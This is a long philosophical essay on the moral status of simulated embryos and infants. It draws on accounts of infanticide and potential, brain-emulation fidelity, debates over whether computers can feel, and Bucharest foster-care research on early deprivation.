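Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss two common criteria for moral status, sentience and sapience. They use "sapience" to mean higher capacities such as self-awareness and the ability to respond to reasons. On a widespread view, many animals have some moral status because they are sentient, and people have more because they are also sapient. This seems to imply that a baby, who is sentient but not sapient, has no higher moral status than an animal with a similar mind, which few people accept.

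The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended this kind of view by arguing that a sense of identity, plans and a stake in one's own future give rights their point. Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, replies that this argument is more plausible for duties than for rights. Someone who can't act morally can't have duties, but we speak of the rights of people whose mental illness or disability prevents them from reasoning.

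*Abortion and Infanticide* (Tooley, 1972) argues that newborn babies have no right to life, a conclusion most people reject. If you ask someone to destroy your car, he doesn't violate your right to it by doing so. Tooley takes this to show that having a right to something depends on being able to want it. He understands a right to life as a right to go on existing as someone who has experiences. To want that, you need the idea of a self that continues over time, and you have to believe that you are one. Tooley thinks newborns have no such idea. He makes allowances for people who are asleep, depressed or brainwashed, but they already have the idea and would want to live if they were awake and well.

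Tooley grants babies and animals some rights. A newborn kitten can want a pain to stop without having an idea of itself, so torturing it violates a right even if killing it painlessly does not. A sentient simulated infant would be in the same position. So would BabyX if it could feel, since it has no explicit representation of itself. In a summary of *Abortion and infanticide*, Tooley calls his conclusion about human infants tentative because research on how the brain develops could change it.

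*Beyond infanticide* argues that accounts like Tooley's also fail to prohibit acts considerably worse than infanticide. A company could commit one such act by editing its simulated infants so that they never formed an idea of themselves. On these accounts, it could then delete them whenever it liked without violating any right to life. If someone did this to human babies, many people would think stunting them was at least as bad as killing them.

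On kind-membership accounts, a baby has full moral status because she belongs to a kind whose members can normally reason. It is unclear which kind a simulated infant belongs to. If the relevant kind is *Homo sapiens*, even a scanned adult who remembers her whole life may fall outside it. If the kind is the group of beings that the same engineers built in the same way, what is normal depends on how often the engineers succeed. If they ran a thousand simulated embryos and only one learned to reason, reasoning would not be normal for that kind, and the one success would lose its status because the others failed.

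Matthew Liao avoids this problem by looking at the individual. He argues that human beings have rights because each has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning genes that can give rise to someone able to act on moral reasons, even if an injury later prevents it. A simulated embryo grown cell by cell would have a model of those genes that did the same job, and it would be odd to require physical DNA. If we don't require it, the simulated infant has the same status as a human infant, though so does the simulated embryo, long before it can feel anything.

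Relational accounts start from a being's ties to other people. Chambers notes that people love some early foetuses and not others, and argues that a foetus can come to have moral claims on those who have taken up the activity of creating a person. This argument suits a simulated infant whose makers intend to raise it. It applies less well to an infant whose makers lose interest or go into receivership, as BabyX's did, because nobody else has taken up the activity. Relational accounts can explain who has to look after an infant, but they have trouble explaining why a stranger may not torture it.

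Coady, in *The common premise for uncommon conclusions*, observes that many defenders of infanticide share an assumption with many strong opponents of abortion, namely that either a newborn and an early embryo both have a right to life or neither does. If moral status depends on sentience, the two differ, because a newborn can suffer and an early embryo can't. On this view, a simulated infant would become a moral patient when it first felt something good or bad, however little it understood.

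Sentience alone doesn't explain why killing a baby is so much worse than killing a mouse, which also feels. In *Moral Status*, Harman (2003) suggests an explanation. She holds that moral status doesn't come in degrees, but that our reasons against harming a being grow with the severity of the harm. A baby and a mouse could then have the same moral status, but killing the baby would be far worse because she would lose more, mostly life she hasn't had yet.

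### Arguments from potential

A newborn can do little that a young animal can't, but she will grow into an adult. According to what Tooley calls the potentiality principle, this already gives her an adult's right to life, because any organism has that right if it will acquire, in the normal course of its development, whatever property gives the right to adults.

In his best-known argument against the principle, Tooley imagines a chemical that, when injected into a kitten, makes it grow up with a brain like a person's, so that it can think and talk. The grown cats would have the same right to life as people. Still, nobody would have a duty to inject every kitten, and killing an uninjected kitten would be no worse than it is now. If someone injected a kitten by accident, Tooley thinks it would not be seriously wrong to give it an antidote, or even to kill it, before it developed any of the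 new abilities. A human foetus or newborn has the same potential as this kitten, so if killing one is wrong, its potential can't be the reason.

The step from the uninjected kitten to the injected one relies on what Tooley calls the moral symmetry principle. According to this principle, deliberately not starting a process is morally the same as deliberately stopping it before it produces anything that matters, provided that the motives are the same and stopping it takes little effort. Many people think that our duty not to interfere with others is stricter than our duty to help them. Tooley replies that they are confusing acts with the motives that usually go with them. Someone who kills usually wants a death, while someone who fails to help may only be lazy. If Jones wants Smith dead, it makes little difference morally whether he shoots Smith or happily fails to warn him about a bomb.

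This judgment of Jones is fair, but Smith has a right to life in both versions of the story. In the kitten case, the dispute is whether anyone with such a right exists yet. A defender of potential can answer that the injection creates someone with that right, and the comparison with Smith doesn't show otherwise.

Feinberg objected more briefly that being on the way to qualifying for a right is not the same as having it. When Jimmy Carter was six, he was a potential president of the United States, but that didn't entitle him to command the army. This is logically correct, so we can't infer a baby's rights directly from the rights of the adult she will become. But potential is still relevant. Unlike a kitten, the six-year-old Carter had a claim to go to school, partly because of what he could become.

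Marquis avoids the inference that Feinberg attacked. He first asks why it is wrong to kill an adult, and answers that killing deprives her of everything valuable she would otherwise have done and enjoyed, including things she doesn't yet value but would have come to value. A young child and a foetus also have such a future, according to Oxford University Press's summary of his argument. A victim can be deprived of this future without understanding the loss.

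This account does not depend on genes or flesh, so it would protect a simulated infant with good decades ahead of it. It would do much less for an infant whose makers never intended to run it past the age of two, or whose simulated world was too bare to offer much of a future worth having. The makers could therefore weaken the infant's claim to life by making its life worse. This worry is mostly theoretical for a human child, because parents don't decide how many good years the world will offer her, as the makers of a simulated infant might.

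Critics have asked whether contraception would be wrong for the same reason as killing. *Killing, Abortion, and Contraception* (Norcross, 1990) examines Marquis's answer. Marquis considers and rejects four possible victims of contraception: a sperm, an egg, the two separately, and the two together. Norcross considers the two together the most promising candidate, but Marquis argues that before fertilisation there are millions of possible combinations and no actual one, so nobody in particular loses a future.

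Jeff McMahan agrees that death is bad because of the future that it takes away, but he discounts the loss if the victim has only a weak psychological connection to that future. A grown woman's plans, memories and affections tie her to the person she will be in ten years. A newborn has almost nothing of the sort. She has more life ahead of her, but a weaker interest now in living it. McMahan calls this a time-relative interest, and it works roughly like this:

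interest in surviving = value of the future × strength of the connection to it

If the connection is scored from 0 to 1, a newborn with 80 good years ahead of her and a connection of 0.05 has an interest worth 4 years, while a woman of 40 with 40 good years ahead and a connection of 0.9 has one worth 36. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the connection precisely, but the example illustrates how a baby's future can matter on this account without giving her the same claim as an adult. Many people will dislike the implication that death is a smaller misfortune for a baby than for her mother.

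Elizabeth Harman bases moral status on what actually happens to a being rather than on what it could become. Harman (1999), in *Creation Ethics*, considers early foetuses, which don't yet have any feature that would by itself give them moral status. Under her Actual Future Principle, an early foetus that will become a person already has some moral status, and one that will die while still an early foetus has none. She can therefore hold both that parents are right to love the foetus that will be their child and that an early abortion needs no moral justification. Harman (2020), in *The Ever Conscious View and the Contingency of Moral Status*, defends a broader version, under which a living being has moral status throughout its life if it is ever conscious, and otherwise never has any.

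This can look like a trick, because someone who has an early abortion also makes it true that there was nobody to wrong. Harman replies that we should ask whether each option would harm a being that would have moral status if we took that option. She gives the example of Alice, who has promised to have lunch with a friend but must see a doctor at that time to avoid creating a child who would suffer horribly for several months and then die. Alice should obviously break her promise, but if she does, the child never exists, so we would miss her reason for breaking it if we considered only the beings that actually have moral status. By the same test, running a simulated embryo in a world that would torment it would harm a being with moral status, whereas never running it would not.

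### Deleting a stored embryo

These accounts differ on what it means to delete a saved simulation. Suppose a laboratory simulates the growth of an embryo, stops the simulation before the embryo can feel anything, and saves it as a file. A backup system then makes a thousand copies of this embryo file. The laboratory has also run a simulated infant through a month of experience, paused it, and saved it in a single infant file. None of the files is running, so deleting them causes no pain. The table shows what deletion would amount to on each account, assuming software can be a moral patient at all.

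| Account | The embryo file | Its thousand copies | The infant file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Wrongs nobody | Wrongs nobody | Causes no suffering, so it is wrong only if losing future experiences counts as a harm |
| Self-awareness (Tooley) | Violates no right | Violates no right | Violates no right to life |
| Kind membership, or the basis for moral agency (Liao) | Kills a being with full status | Kills a thousand of them | Kills a being with full status |
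| Relations (Chambers) | Wrongs it only if someone has set out to create a person from it | Wrongs no copy that is a mere spare | Breaks faith with an infant whom someone has begun to raise |
| Valuable future (Marquis) | Seriously wrong if it would have run | Seriously wrong for each copy that would have run | Seriously wrong if it would have resumed |
| Time-relative interests (McMahan) | Harms nobody | Harms nobody | Sets back a weak interest |
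| Ever conscious (Harman) | Wrongs nobody | Wrongs nobody | Harms a being with moral status |

The potentiality principle fits the embryo file badly because the file has no normal course of development. An embryo in the womb usually grows unless something stops it, whereas a file stays as it is until someone runs it. A simulated embryo that is already running is closer to a pregnancy. It also illustrates Tooley's symmetry principle better than the kitten does, because one command starts it and another stops it, and neither takes any effort. Suppose a technician starts the embryo and stops it a second later, before anything in it can feel. It is hard to believe that this is far worse than never starting it.

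Applying Marquis's account to an embryo file requires asking what would have happened if the file had not been deleted. If the laboratory had planned to run the file on Monday, deleting it on Sunday would take away a future. But the laboratory could cancel the plan first and delete the file a week later, when the file would have no future to lose. Marquis might say that cancelling the plan was the wrongful act, but then every decision not to run a viable embryo file would be wrong in the same way.

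Copying poses a much harder problem for accounts on which the potential to become a person is enough for full moral status. If the embryo file has that potential, so does every copy. Deleting a thousand backups would then be like killing a thousand people, and an error in the backup software could create a million more beings with a right to life. If the symmetry principle is also sound, failing to make another copy would be as bad as deleting one.

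A defender could say that identical files share a single claim, which lasts as long as one file remains. Deleting the thousand copies would then wrong nobody, and only deleting the last file would matter. This is a sensible way to treat backups, but it gives up the idea that each embryo counts for its own sake, since any one of them would be as replaceable as a copy of a book.

Marquis can avoid the multiplication, because a spare that nobody would have run has no future to lose. But it is unclear which future, if any, belongs to a stored file. A computer runs a file by reading it into memory, which leaves the file on the disk unchanged. If the running infant is a new being, the file never had a future of its own. If the file is an early stage of whatever runs from it, loading it on a thousand machines makes it an early stage of a thousand infants, who will lead different lives. Marquis could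 say that contraception had no particular victim, whereas here there is a particular file without a particular future. The same uncertainty affects Harman's view, which also depends on what happens later to the very same being.

We shouldn't dismiss a being just because it can easily be copied. Someone could also make a thousand copies of a paused adult emulation. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that if one person split into five and one of the five died ten minutes later, this would be less of a tragedy than the death of someone unique, but they see no general reason to value the lives of artificial beings less. Each copy of the adult has her memories, her plans and people she wants to see again. The embryo file has only its potential, so if that potential counts for less because it is so easy to multiply, the file has no other basis for a moral claim.

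On Harman's view, an embryo file that someone is going to run already has moral status, much like a foetus whose mother will carry it to term. Careless editing of the file could wrong the embryo in the same way that smoking during such a pregnancy can wrong the foetus.

The infant file is different because somebody has already lived through the month it records. Tooley would still deny it a right to life, since a month-old infant has no idea of itself as a continuing being. For Harman, the infant has moral status even while paused, and deleting it takes away the rest of its life, so there is a strong reason not to delete it. That reason disappears if no machine will ever be able to run the file again. Harman similarly holds that permanently unconscious patients keep their moral status, but that ending their lives often does them no harm.

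Her view draws a sharp line between the infant file and the embryo file. Suppose the laboratory runs two identical embryos and stops one just before it would have felt anything and the other just after. On her view, only the second has moral status, and it has a whole life to lose. Harman considers a similar objection, about a foetus that dies after a single moment of consciousness. Lovering, in *The Ever Conscious View*, raises several objections and concludes that the view is implausible as it stands. McMahan's account deals with the two embryos more easily, because one moment of feeling creates almost no connection to a future. Over a month the connection would grow a little, as the infant came to recognise voices and expect to be fed. The drawback is that the infant file gets only modest protection. Both accounts still give the infant a claim that the embryo file lacks, and neither requires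 that the infant be able to reason.

When feeling begins matters a great deal for McCluskey's idea of testing simulated embryos in large numbers. Harman (2007) argues in *How Is the Ethics of Stem Cell Research Different from the Ethics of Abortion?* that if embryos have even some moral status, it is wrong to create and then destroy them for their cells, although abortion may still be permissible. On her view, a simulated embryo that never feels anything would have no moral status, so researchers would need to know when feeling could begin before starting the first run.

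## How faithful the model of the brain must be

If a simulated embryo gains moral status when it first feels something, its makers need to know what kind of model could feel. That depends partly on brain fidelity, which is how closely a model matches the workings of the nervous system it represents. People often conflate two claims about fidelity. One is that fidelity is evidence of experience, so the more closely a model resembles a baby's brain, the more reason we have to think it feels what a baby feels. The other is that fidelity produces experience, so a model feels because it does what the brain does.

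A model's fidelity to the brain could be good evidence that it has feelings, even if most of the copied detail plays no part in producing them. Suppose that one circuit in the brain produces all pain, but nobody knows which one. A model that copies the whole brain probably includes that circuit, so we should expect it to feel pain, even though its makers could have left out almost everything else.

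The evidence has a limit, though. The chance that a model feels anything has two parts:

chance that it feels = chance that software can feel at all × chance that this model includes what feeling requires, if software can feel

More fidelity directly raises only the chance that a model includes what feeling requires. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that software can feel should give even a perfect emulation only a 30 per cent chance of feeling. If a rough model has a one in ten chance of including what feeling requires, she should give it 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two people can agree completely about how good a model is and still disagree about whether it feels.

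### Levels of detail

A modeller can represent a brain at many levels of detail. At a coarse level, a few equations describe the average activity of each region. The Tokyo foetus and the Berkeley fly are more detailed, but they still treat each neuron as a single point with a single voltage. Models in the tradition of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley divide a neuron into many segments. The voltage V of each segment follows

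C dV/dt = I − Σ gₖ(V − Eₖ).

Here C is the capacitance of the cell membrane, I is the current arriving from synapses and neighbouring segments, and the sum covers each kind of ion channel. gₖ is the conductance of channels of kind k, which changes as they open and close, and Eₖ is the voltage at which their current stops. Finer models could add the cell's metabolism, its proteins and, in principle, every molecule.

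Nobody could track every molecule in a brain, so the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom relies on scale separation, the condition that there is some level at which a model can reproduce what the brain does without representing anything below it. Bridge builders rely on a similar condition when they ignore quantum mechanics.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, describes recent attempts to measure whether such a level exists. Let Y be a coarse description of a system and X its microscopic detail. The coarse level is informationally closed if

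P(next Y | present Y) = P(next Y | present Y and present X),

which means that knowing the detail never improves a prediction. Engineers design computers to meet this condition, and for this reason the same program gives the same result on different machines. Seth suspects that brains meet it only partly or not at all, because evolution had no reason to keep the levels apart.

The evidence so far is mixed. Collins describes a study in which Ujfalussy and colleagues replaced a very detailed model of a neuron's branches with a much simpler one, and the two behaved very similarly. This supports scale separation, but the study only compared one model with another. Huang and colleagues built a rough fly brain from more than 20,000 reconstructed neurons. It was more stable and fired in more varied patterns with its estimated wiring than with random wiring, so a model can't leave out which neurons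 connect to which. Collins therefore doubts that models with only typical connections, like those of the Human Brain Project, could reproduce an animal's behaviour.

The level of detail a model needs also depends on its purpose. A model might predict how a neuron fires over the next second but not how it will grow over the next year. Nobody knows which level is enough for feeling, because nobody can compare a model's pain with the original brain's the way Ujfalussy's team compared voltages.

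### Why a faithful emulation might feel

Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Computational functionalists add that the relevant activity is computation. If they are right, a faithful enough emulation of a baby would feel what the baby feels, because it would carry out the same computations.

Schwitzgebel and Garza assumed that the woman with the gradually replaced brain would stay conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that someone like her would, provided that each silicon neuron responds to every input exactly as the old one did, so that her behaviour doesn't change. If her experience faded during the replacement, she would still describe bright colours and sharp pains while experiencing less and less of either. Chalmers finds this much less plausible than her experience staying the same.

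Seth collects several replies to the neuron-replacement argument. Ned Block says that it begs the question, because if consciousness depends on living tissue, replacing neurons with silicon would change the person's experience, and she might not notice. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that silicon neurons could behave exactly like living ones. Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes straight through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would need to detect it at an unmanageable number of points. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signalling also helps keep the cell alive.

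These are serious problems for anyone who wants to put silicon neurons into a living brain, but less so for an emulation, which can treat nitric oxide as one more quantity that spreads through simulated tissue. Doing so requires a more detailed model and much more computing.

The story is also persuasive largely because of what the woman tells us. A newborn can't tell us anything, so if her experience faded during the same operation, we would have only her cries and movements to go by. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg as saying that we may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. An adult emulation could answer. If it said yes and we believed it, we would have some reason to think that an infant modelled at the same level of detail could feel too.

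### Whether the hardware matters

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) raises the possibility that consciousness arises from the brain's way of passing information back and forth between electrical and chemical signals. If simulating this exchange is enough, emulators need a finer model, perhaps one that goes below the level of whole neurons. If the chemicals have to be real, no amount of detail in the software will make an emulation conscious.

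Integrated information theory also makes physical hardware decisive, though it doesn't require living tissue. As Seth summarises it, the theory identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects in a physical system that is, roughly, most integrated. Under the theory, a network whose signals only travel forwards has no consciousness, while one with the right kind of physical feedback loops has some, whatever it is made of. An emulation on a conventional computer may represent billions of loops, but the physical causes and effects are those of the processor and its memory, and a more faithful model changes only the program that runs on them.

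Engineers could respond by building different chips. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which has the same relevant physical properties and causal processes. The paper discusses neuromorphic computers, whose hardware contains physically connected artificial neurons. Under integrated information theory, an emulated infant might have feelings when run on a neuromorphic computer but not on an ordinary server. Moving her between the two could start or end her experience without changing her behavior.

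The unfolding argument is that engineers can in principle replace a network that has loops with a larger one that has none and responds in the same way over any fixed period. Under integrated information theory, only the network with loops is conscious, but no experiment that relies on behaviour could confirm this. Many scientists consider this a reason to distrust the theory.

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives, including those from inside the body. Predictions about the body mainly serve to control it, for example by keeping its temperature and blood sugar within safe limits. Feelings are good or bad because they reflect how well this control is working. The same regulation continues inside each cell, which has to keep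 rebuilding itself to exist. Seth calls this autopoiesis, or self-production, and concludes that there is probably no dividing line between staying alive and computing.

On this view, when a simulated infant is hungry, a number falls and she cries, but nothing starves, and the computer runs equally well whether or not she is fed. Seth points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts rain. One could object that simulated rain would feel wet to someone inside the simulation. Seth replies that this assumes what is in dispute, that someone inside could feel anything.

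A reader commenting on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives a better answer by pointing out that a simulated calculator really does add. So the rain example can't show whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition. Seth accepts that simulating a computation carries it out. He objects only to assuming that consciousness is a computation.

Other replies question how Seth connects life to consciousness. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes biological naturalism but thinks Seth's reliance on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, suspects that most of the properties Seth discusses aren't unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence* considers it very unlikely that we can set convincing limits on what a conscious being could be made of, because very simple systems have unexpected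 abilities and hybrids of living and engineered material now exist.

Biological naturalists may be claiming that living tissue does something no computer can do. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) argue in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* that this claim can be tested if someone names the feature and shows both that computers can't have it and that consciousness changes when that feature changes. They don't think anyone has done this yet. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way a neuron's branches combine signals, but nobody has shown that a computer couldn't combine them in the same way.

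Others point out that brains vary continuously while digital computers round numbers off. In a chaotic system, a tiny rounding error soon leads to a very different outcome. Klatzmann and Doerig reply that weather is chaotic too, and computers still model the size, speed and formation of hurricanes well. A simulation can differ from the real system from day to day and still get the general pattern right.

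Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* uses frogs to test the claim that computers can't do what consciousness requires. If frogs are conscious, the claim implies that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's abilities. None can yet, but Schwitzgebel sees no argument that none ever will. A newborn, who can't yet hold up her head, seems easier to match than the child she becomes. If an emulated infant did grow up to talk, joke and make friends, that would be strong evidence against the claim that tissue has abilities computers lack. Someone who began with a 30 per cent chance that software can feel should then raise that estimate.

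Biological naturalists may instead mean that tissue matters even if a computer could do everything that tissue does. The emulated child's success would then prove nothing. Klatzmann and Doerig imagine a patient in whom a chip has replaced a part of the brain crucial for consciousness. If the chip processes information in the same way, she passes every test and insists that she is conscious, so no experiment could show that she isn't. They call the idea that tissue matters in this way scientifically inert but admit that it could be true. Scientists may have good reason to work on something else, but a laboratory deciding how to treat an infant can't dismiss a possibility just because nobody can test it, and this applies equally to the possibility that software feels.

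A similar dispute arises over growth. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) cites the view that a mind has to grow through a history of keeping its body in balance. The paper considers the reply that developers also "grow" an AI by training it, but answers that training only adjusts numbers on a machine that stays the same, whereas an embryo physically builds itself. A simulated embryo would resemble a real one more closely than a trained network does, because it would also model this construction. But the machine running the simulation would still stay the same, so anyone who requires physical self-construction would have no more reason to attribute a mind to a simulated embryo than to an emulation of a scanned brain.

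*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) concludes that high confidence either way is hard to justify because all sides rely on somewhat speculative theories. Seth says his own case may be wrong altogether and warns that accidentally creating conscious machines would be an ethical catastrophe.

### The principle of analogy

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for treating virtual animals until the dispute is settled: we should assume that an emulation has the mental properties of the original unless someone shows otherwise. If pinching a mouse's tail hurts the mouse, we should assume that pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail may hurt too. Researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out the systems that produce pain.

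He doesn't extend this concern to every program. Live Science reports that he once switched off his office computer, realised he was deleting a neural network, and wondered whether he had killed something. He decided the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he stepped on when he crossed the floor.

The principle works well for an exact copy, but the first emulations will be only partly accurate. An emulated mouse might have accurate pain pathways but lack the receptors that morphine acts on. Treating it like a real mouse would mean giving it virtual morphine before surgery, which would do nothing. Leaving out the pain systems is safer, but only if researchers know which systems those are.

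A faulty copy may also feel things that the original would not. Some people with nerve damage find a light touch painful. If an emulated mouse had too little inhibition in its pain pathways, stroking it could hurt, and a researcher who considered only what hurts real mice would have no reason to stop. For other models, the principle is too cautious. The Tokyo foetus lacks everything between the cortex and the spinal cord, so we have little reason to think it can feel everything a real foetus of the same age might.

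A better version of the principle would start with the original's capacities, remove those whose mechanisms are clearly absent, and treat distorted mechanisms as a reason for more care. A simulated embryo, which has no particular original, would be compared with a human embryo or foetus at the same stage. The principle does not apply to Turing's child machine, which is not a copy of anything.

### Flawed copies

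In his 2003 book *Being No One*, Thomas Metzinger worried about partial success in building conscious machines. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he asks what we would say to researchers who wanted money to genetically engineer infants with cognitive and emotional impairments in order to study their development. Probably no ethics committee in a democracy would approve. Yet he thinks the first conscious machines could be like these infants. They would have all kinds of deficits, experience them, and have nobody to represent them on any committee.

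Metzinger makes a strong argument about what researchers should be permitted to do. Nobody would let them impair a child on purpose, and it isn't much better to create children by a method that will predictably impair them. He is less convincing when he suggests that the machines would suffer from the deficits themselves. Someone born without colour vision doesn't miss colour. A deficit causes suffering when it is painful or leaves someone with a need she can't meet, as when an infant craves comfort but can't recognise a face or voice.

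Whether low fidelity makes suffering less likely therefore depends on how the model falls short. It can be crude, with little that could produce a feeling, or detailed but inaccurate. The numbers below are invented and use the earlier 30 per cent ceiling.

| Simulated infant | Chance that it feels | Chance of serious distress if it feels | Overall chance of serious distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
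| Detailed but faulty | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Nearly exact, well cared for | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |

On these numbers, the detailed but faulty infant is by far the greatest worry, and every project that aims at an exact copy will probably have to pass through that stage. The figures for distress are the weakest part of the example, because damage can dull pain as well as cause it. But even a 10 per cent chance of distress in the faulty infant would give an overall figure of 2 per cent, still higher than for either of the others.

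Suffering is less likely in a crude model, but errors in a detailed one can make suffering harder to recognise. Babies show distress by crying, grimacing and pulling away, and carers have little else to go on. If a fault lay between a simulated infant's distress and its simulated face, the infant could suffer without any sign. A fault elsewhere could make it scream while it felt nothing. Seth worries that artificial suffering might take forms so unlike ours that we wouldn't notice it.

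A laboratory then has to decide what to do with emulated infants that are damaged or in distress. Sandberg's *Being Nice to Software Animals and Babies* (2014) has a section on handling flawed and distressed versions. He told Live Science that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of", and that it might be wrong to switch them off. In a talk that Gizmodo reported, he said that an emulation might have rights and still lead a life not worth experiencing, or be unable to say what it wants. He asked when we should switch such emulations off and whether we should store them indefinitely.

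Storage at least stops any distress and leaves time to find a repair. A better version made from the same scan would not have the fault, but the damaged infant would still be in storage, unrepaired. An adult volunteer could leave instructions in case her emulation went wrong, but an infant cannot, so someone else would have to decide for it.

### Growing a brain instead of copying one

A brain scan shows where the neurons ended up and which of them connect, so the modeller doesn't have to know how they got there. Someone who simulates an embryo does, because the program needs rules for when each cell divides, where it moves, which genes it switches on, and which connections it forms and later loses. The rules also have to account for how neural activity and wiring change each other.

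Growth also makes it harder to achieve scale separation, which would let a model leave out finer detail. A modeller can perhaps ignore most of what happens inside a cell's nucleus when simulating a few seconds, but not when simulating nine months of growth, because what happens there determines what kind of cell it becomes. Starting from a scan of an infant avoids only part of this problem. The scan supplies a newborn's wiring, but the model still needs rules for everything that changes afterwards.

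To illustrate McCluskey's worry about compounding errors, suppose that one type of neuron descends from a single founding cell through 40 rounds of division, and that the simulation produces slightly too many cells in every round. An excess of 1 per cent per round would multiply the final number by about 1.5 (1.01⁴⁰), and an excess of 5 per cent would multiply it by about 7 (1.05⁴⁰). If the error affected neurons that excite others but not those that inhibit them, the infant might have constant seizures.

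The illustration makes growth look more fragile than it probably is, because it assumes that every error goes in the same direction. If each round were equally likely to produce too many cells or too few, most of the errors would cancel, and the final number would typically be off by about 6 per cent in one case and about a third in the other. Real embryos also correct themselves. When an early embryo splits into identical twins, each half starts with fewer cells than usual and still grows into a complete baby. A simulation would correct itself only if its makers understood the correcting mechanisms and included them.

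A simulated embryo also doesn't have to turn into any particular child. Klatzmann and Doerig's comparison with the weather helps explain why. A climate model can be right about winters without predicting the snow on a given day, and a growth model can be good enough if it reliably produces healthy infants. Random errors may only make one healthy infant different from another, but a mistake in the rules, such as a constant 5 per cent excess, would harm every infant the program produced.

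Mistakes in a growth program are also harder to catch than mistakes in a scan. A laboratory can compare a scanned brain with the original tissue before running anything, but it can test a growth program only by growing a brain. Some faults would appear within the first few simulated days, when there is nobody to harm. Others, such as a missing signal that should calm a newborn when someone holds her, might not appear until the simulated brain had reached the newborn stage.

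## How faithful the simulated surroundings must be

A perfect copy of a newborn's brain would still need a world to grow up in. Environmental fidelity is the degree to which simulated surroundings give a growing mind what the real world would. The simulated Tokyo foetus learned to tell the parts of its body apart less well on a simulated bed than in a simulated womb. A newborn needs far more than suitable physical surroundings, including other people, so a simulated room with nobody in it could harm her however well her makers had copied her brain.

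### What an infant needs from the world

Parts of the brain develop normally only if they get the right experience in time. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed this by depriving young cats and monkeys of sight in one eye. As Nelson, Zeanah and Fox recount in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (2019), the other eye took over areas of the visual cortex that the deprived eye would normally have used, and the animals' vision was abnormal. After a certain age, normal organisation was much harder to achieve.

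Such a window is called a sensitive period if recovery afterwards is difficult and perhaps incomplete, and a critical period if the damage is permanent. Nelson and colleagues use "critical" throughout but admit that nearly all the periods they describe are probably only sensitive.

Much of the experience a human infant needs comes from an adult. A father who notices that his daughter is overtired and calms her is regulating a stress system she can't yet regulate herself. Babies usually become attached to particular people by seven to nine months, and only extreme neglect prevents this.

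It is hard to list everything a caregiver supplies. The researcher Myron Hofer varied a mother rat's milk, warmth, smell and movements separately, and found that each helped regulate her pups' bodies. He called them "hidden regulators" because observing the animals' behaviour did not reveal them. The designers of a simulated nursery would need a similar list for human babies, and nobody has a complete one. They might reproduce the voices and faces accurately but leave out a smell that turns out to matter.

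### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

The best evidence on what babies lose without a family comes from Romania, which in 2001 had tens of thousands of abandoned children and a government considering alternatives to institutions. In the Bucharest institutions that researchers studied, each caregiver looked after about twelve children, according to the review *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*. The children had food and shelter, but they ate, slept and used the toilet on a shared timetable, and the staff rarely responded to them individually.

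The researchers screened 187 children aged 6 to 31 months from all six of the city's institutions for young children. They excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, then drew names from a hat to assign half of the other 136 to foster families and half to the usual care. Foster care barely existed in Bucharest, so the team recruited 56 families and paid them a salary. Social workers visited the families, weekly at first, and encouraged the foster parents to love the children and commit to them. The fostered children were almost 23 months old on average when they moved, and ranged from nearly 7 months to 33 months.

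The trial ended when the children were four and a half, and the government took over the foster families. No child stayed in an institution solely because of the study, and by age 18 all but 13 of the children in the usual-care group had moved to families too. The researchers still compare the two groups as originally assigned. This keeps the comparison fair, but they are mostly comparing children who joined families early with children who joined them later, so the results probably understate the harm of never having a family.

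*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combines 7,088 measurements of the children between 30 months and 18 years old. The table gives the average difference between the foster and usual-care groups.

| Outcome | Foster group compared with usual care, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 higher |
| Height, weight and head size | 0.28 higher |
| Alpha waves in the brain's electrical activity | No clear difference |
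| Signs of reactive attachment disorder (a child seldom seeks comfort from anyone) | 0.61 lower |
| Signs of disinhibited social engagement (a child treats strangers like family) | 0.35 lower |
| Anxiety, low mood and similar problems | 0.22 lower |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | No clear difference overall, but lower in adolescence |
| Signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | No clear difference |

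The largest effects are on attachment, but they rely on caregivers' reports, and foster parents may describe their children more kindly than institution staff do. The IQ scores don't rely on these reports. At four and a half, the foster group averaged 81, the usual-care group 73, and a comparison group of Bucharest children who had always lived with their parents 109. Foster care had closed about a fifth of the gap between the usual-care group and the children raised by their parents. The institutions may not have caused all of that gap, since the abandoned children had also weighed less at birth. In *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) report that at 18 the foster group was still 9 IQ points ahead of the usual-care group, and that better caregiving and more secure attachment partly explained the difference.

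Children who joined a family earlier did better at first. On a developmental test at three and a half, those who joined before 18 months averaged 94, those who joined between 18 and 24 months averaged 89, and those who joined later averaged about 80. Nelson and colleagues give a cut-off for each ability. Children gained most in language if they joined a family by 15 months, and in security of attachment if they joined by 24 months.

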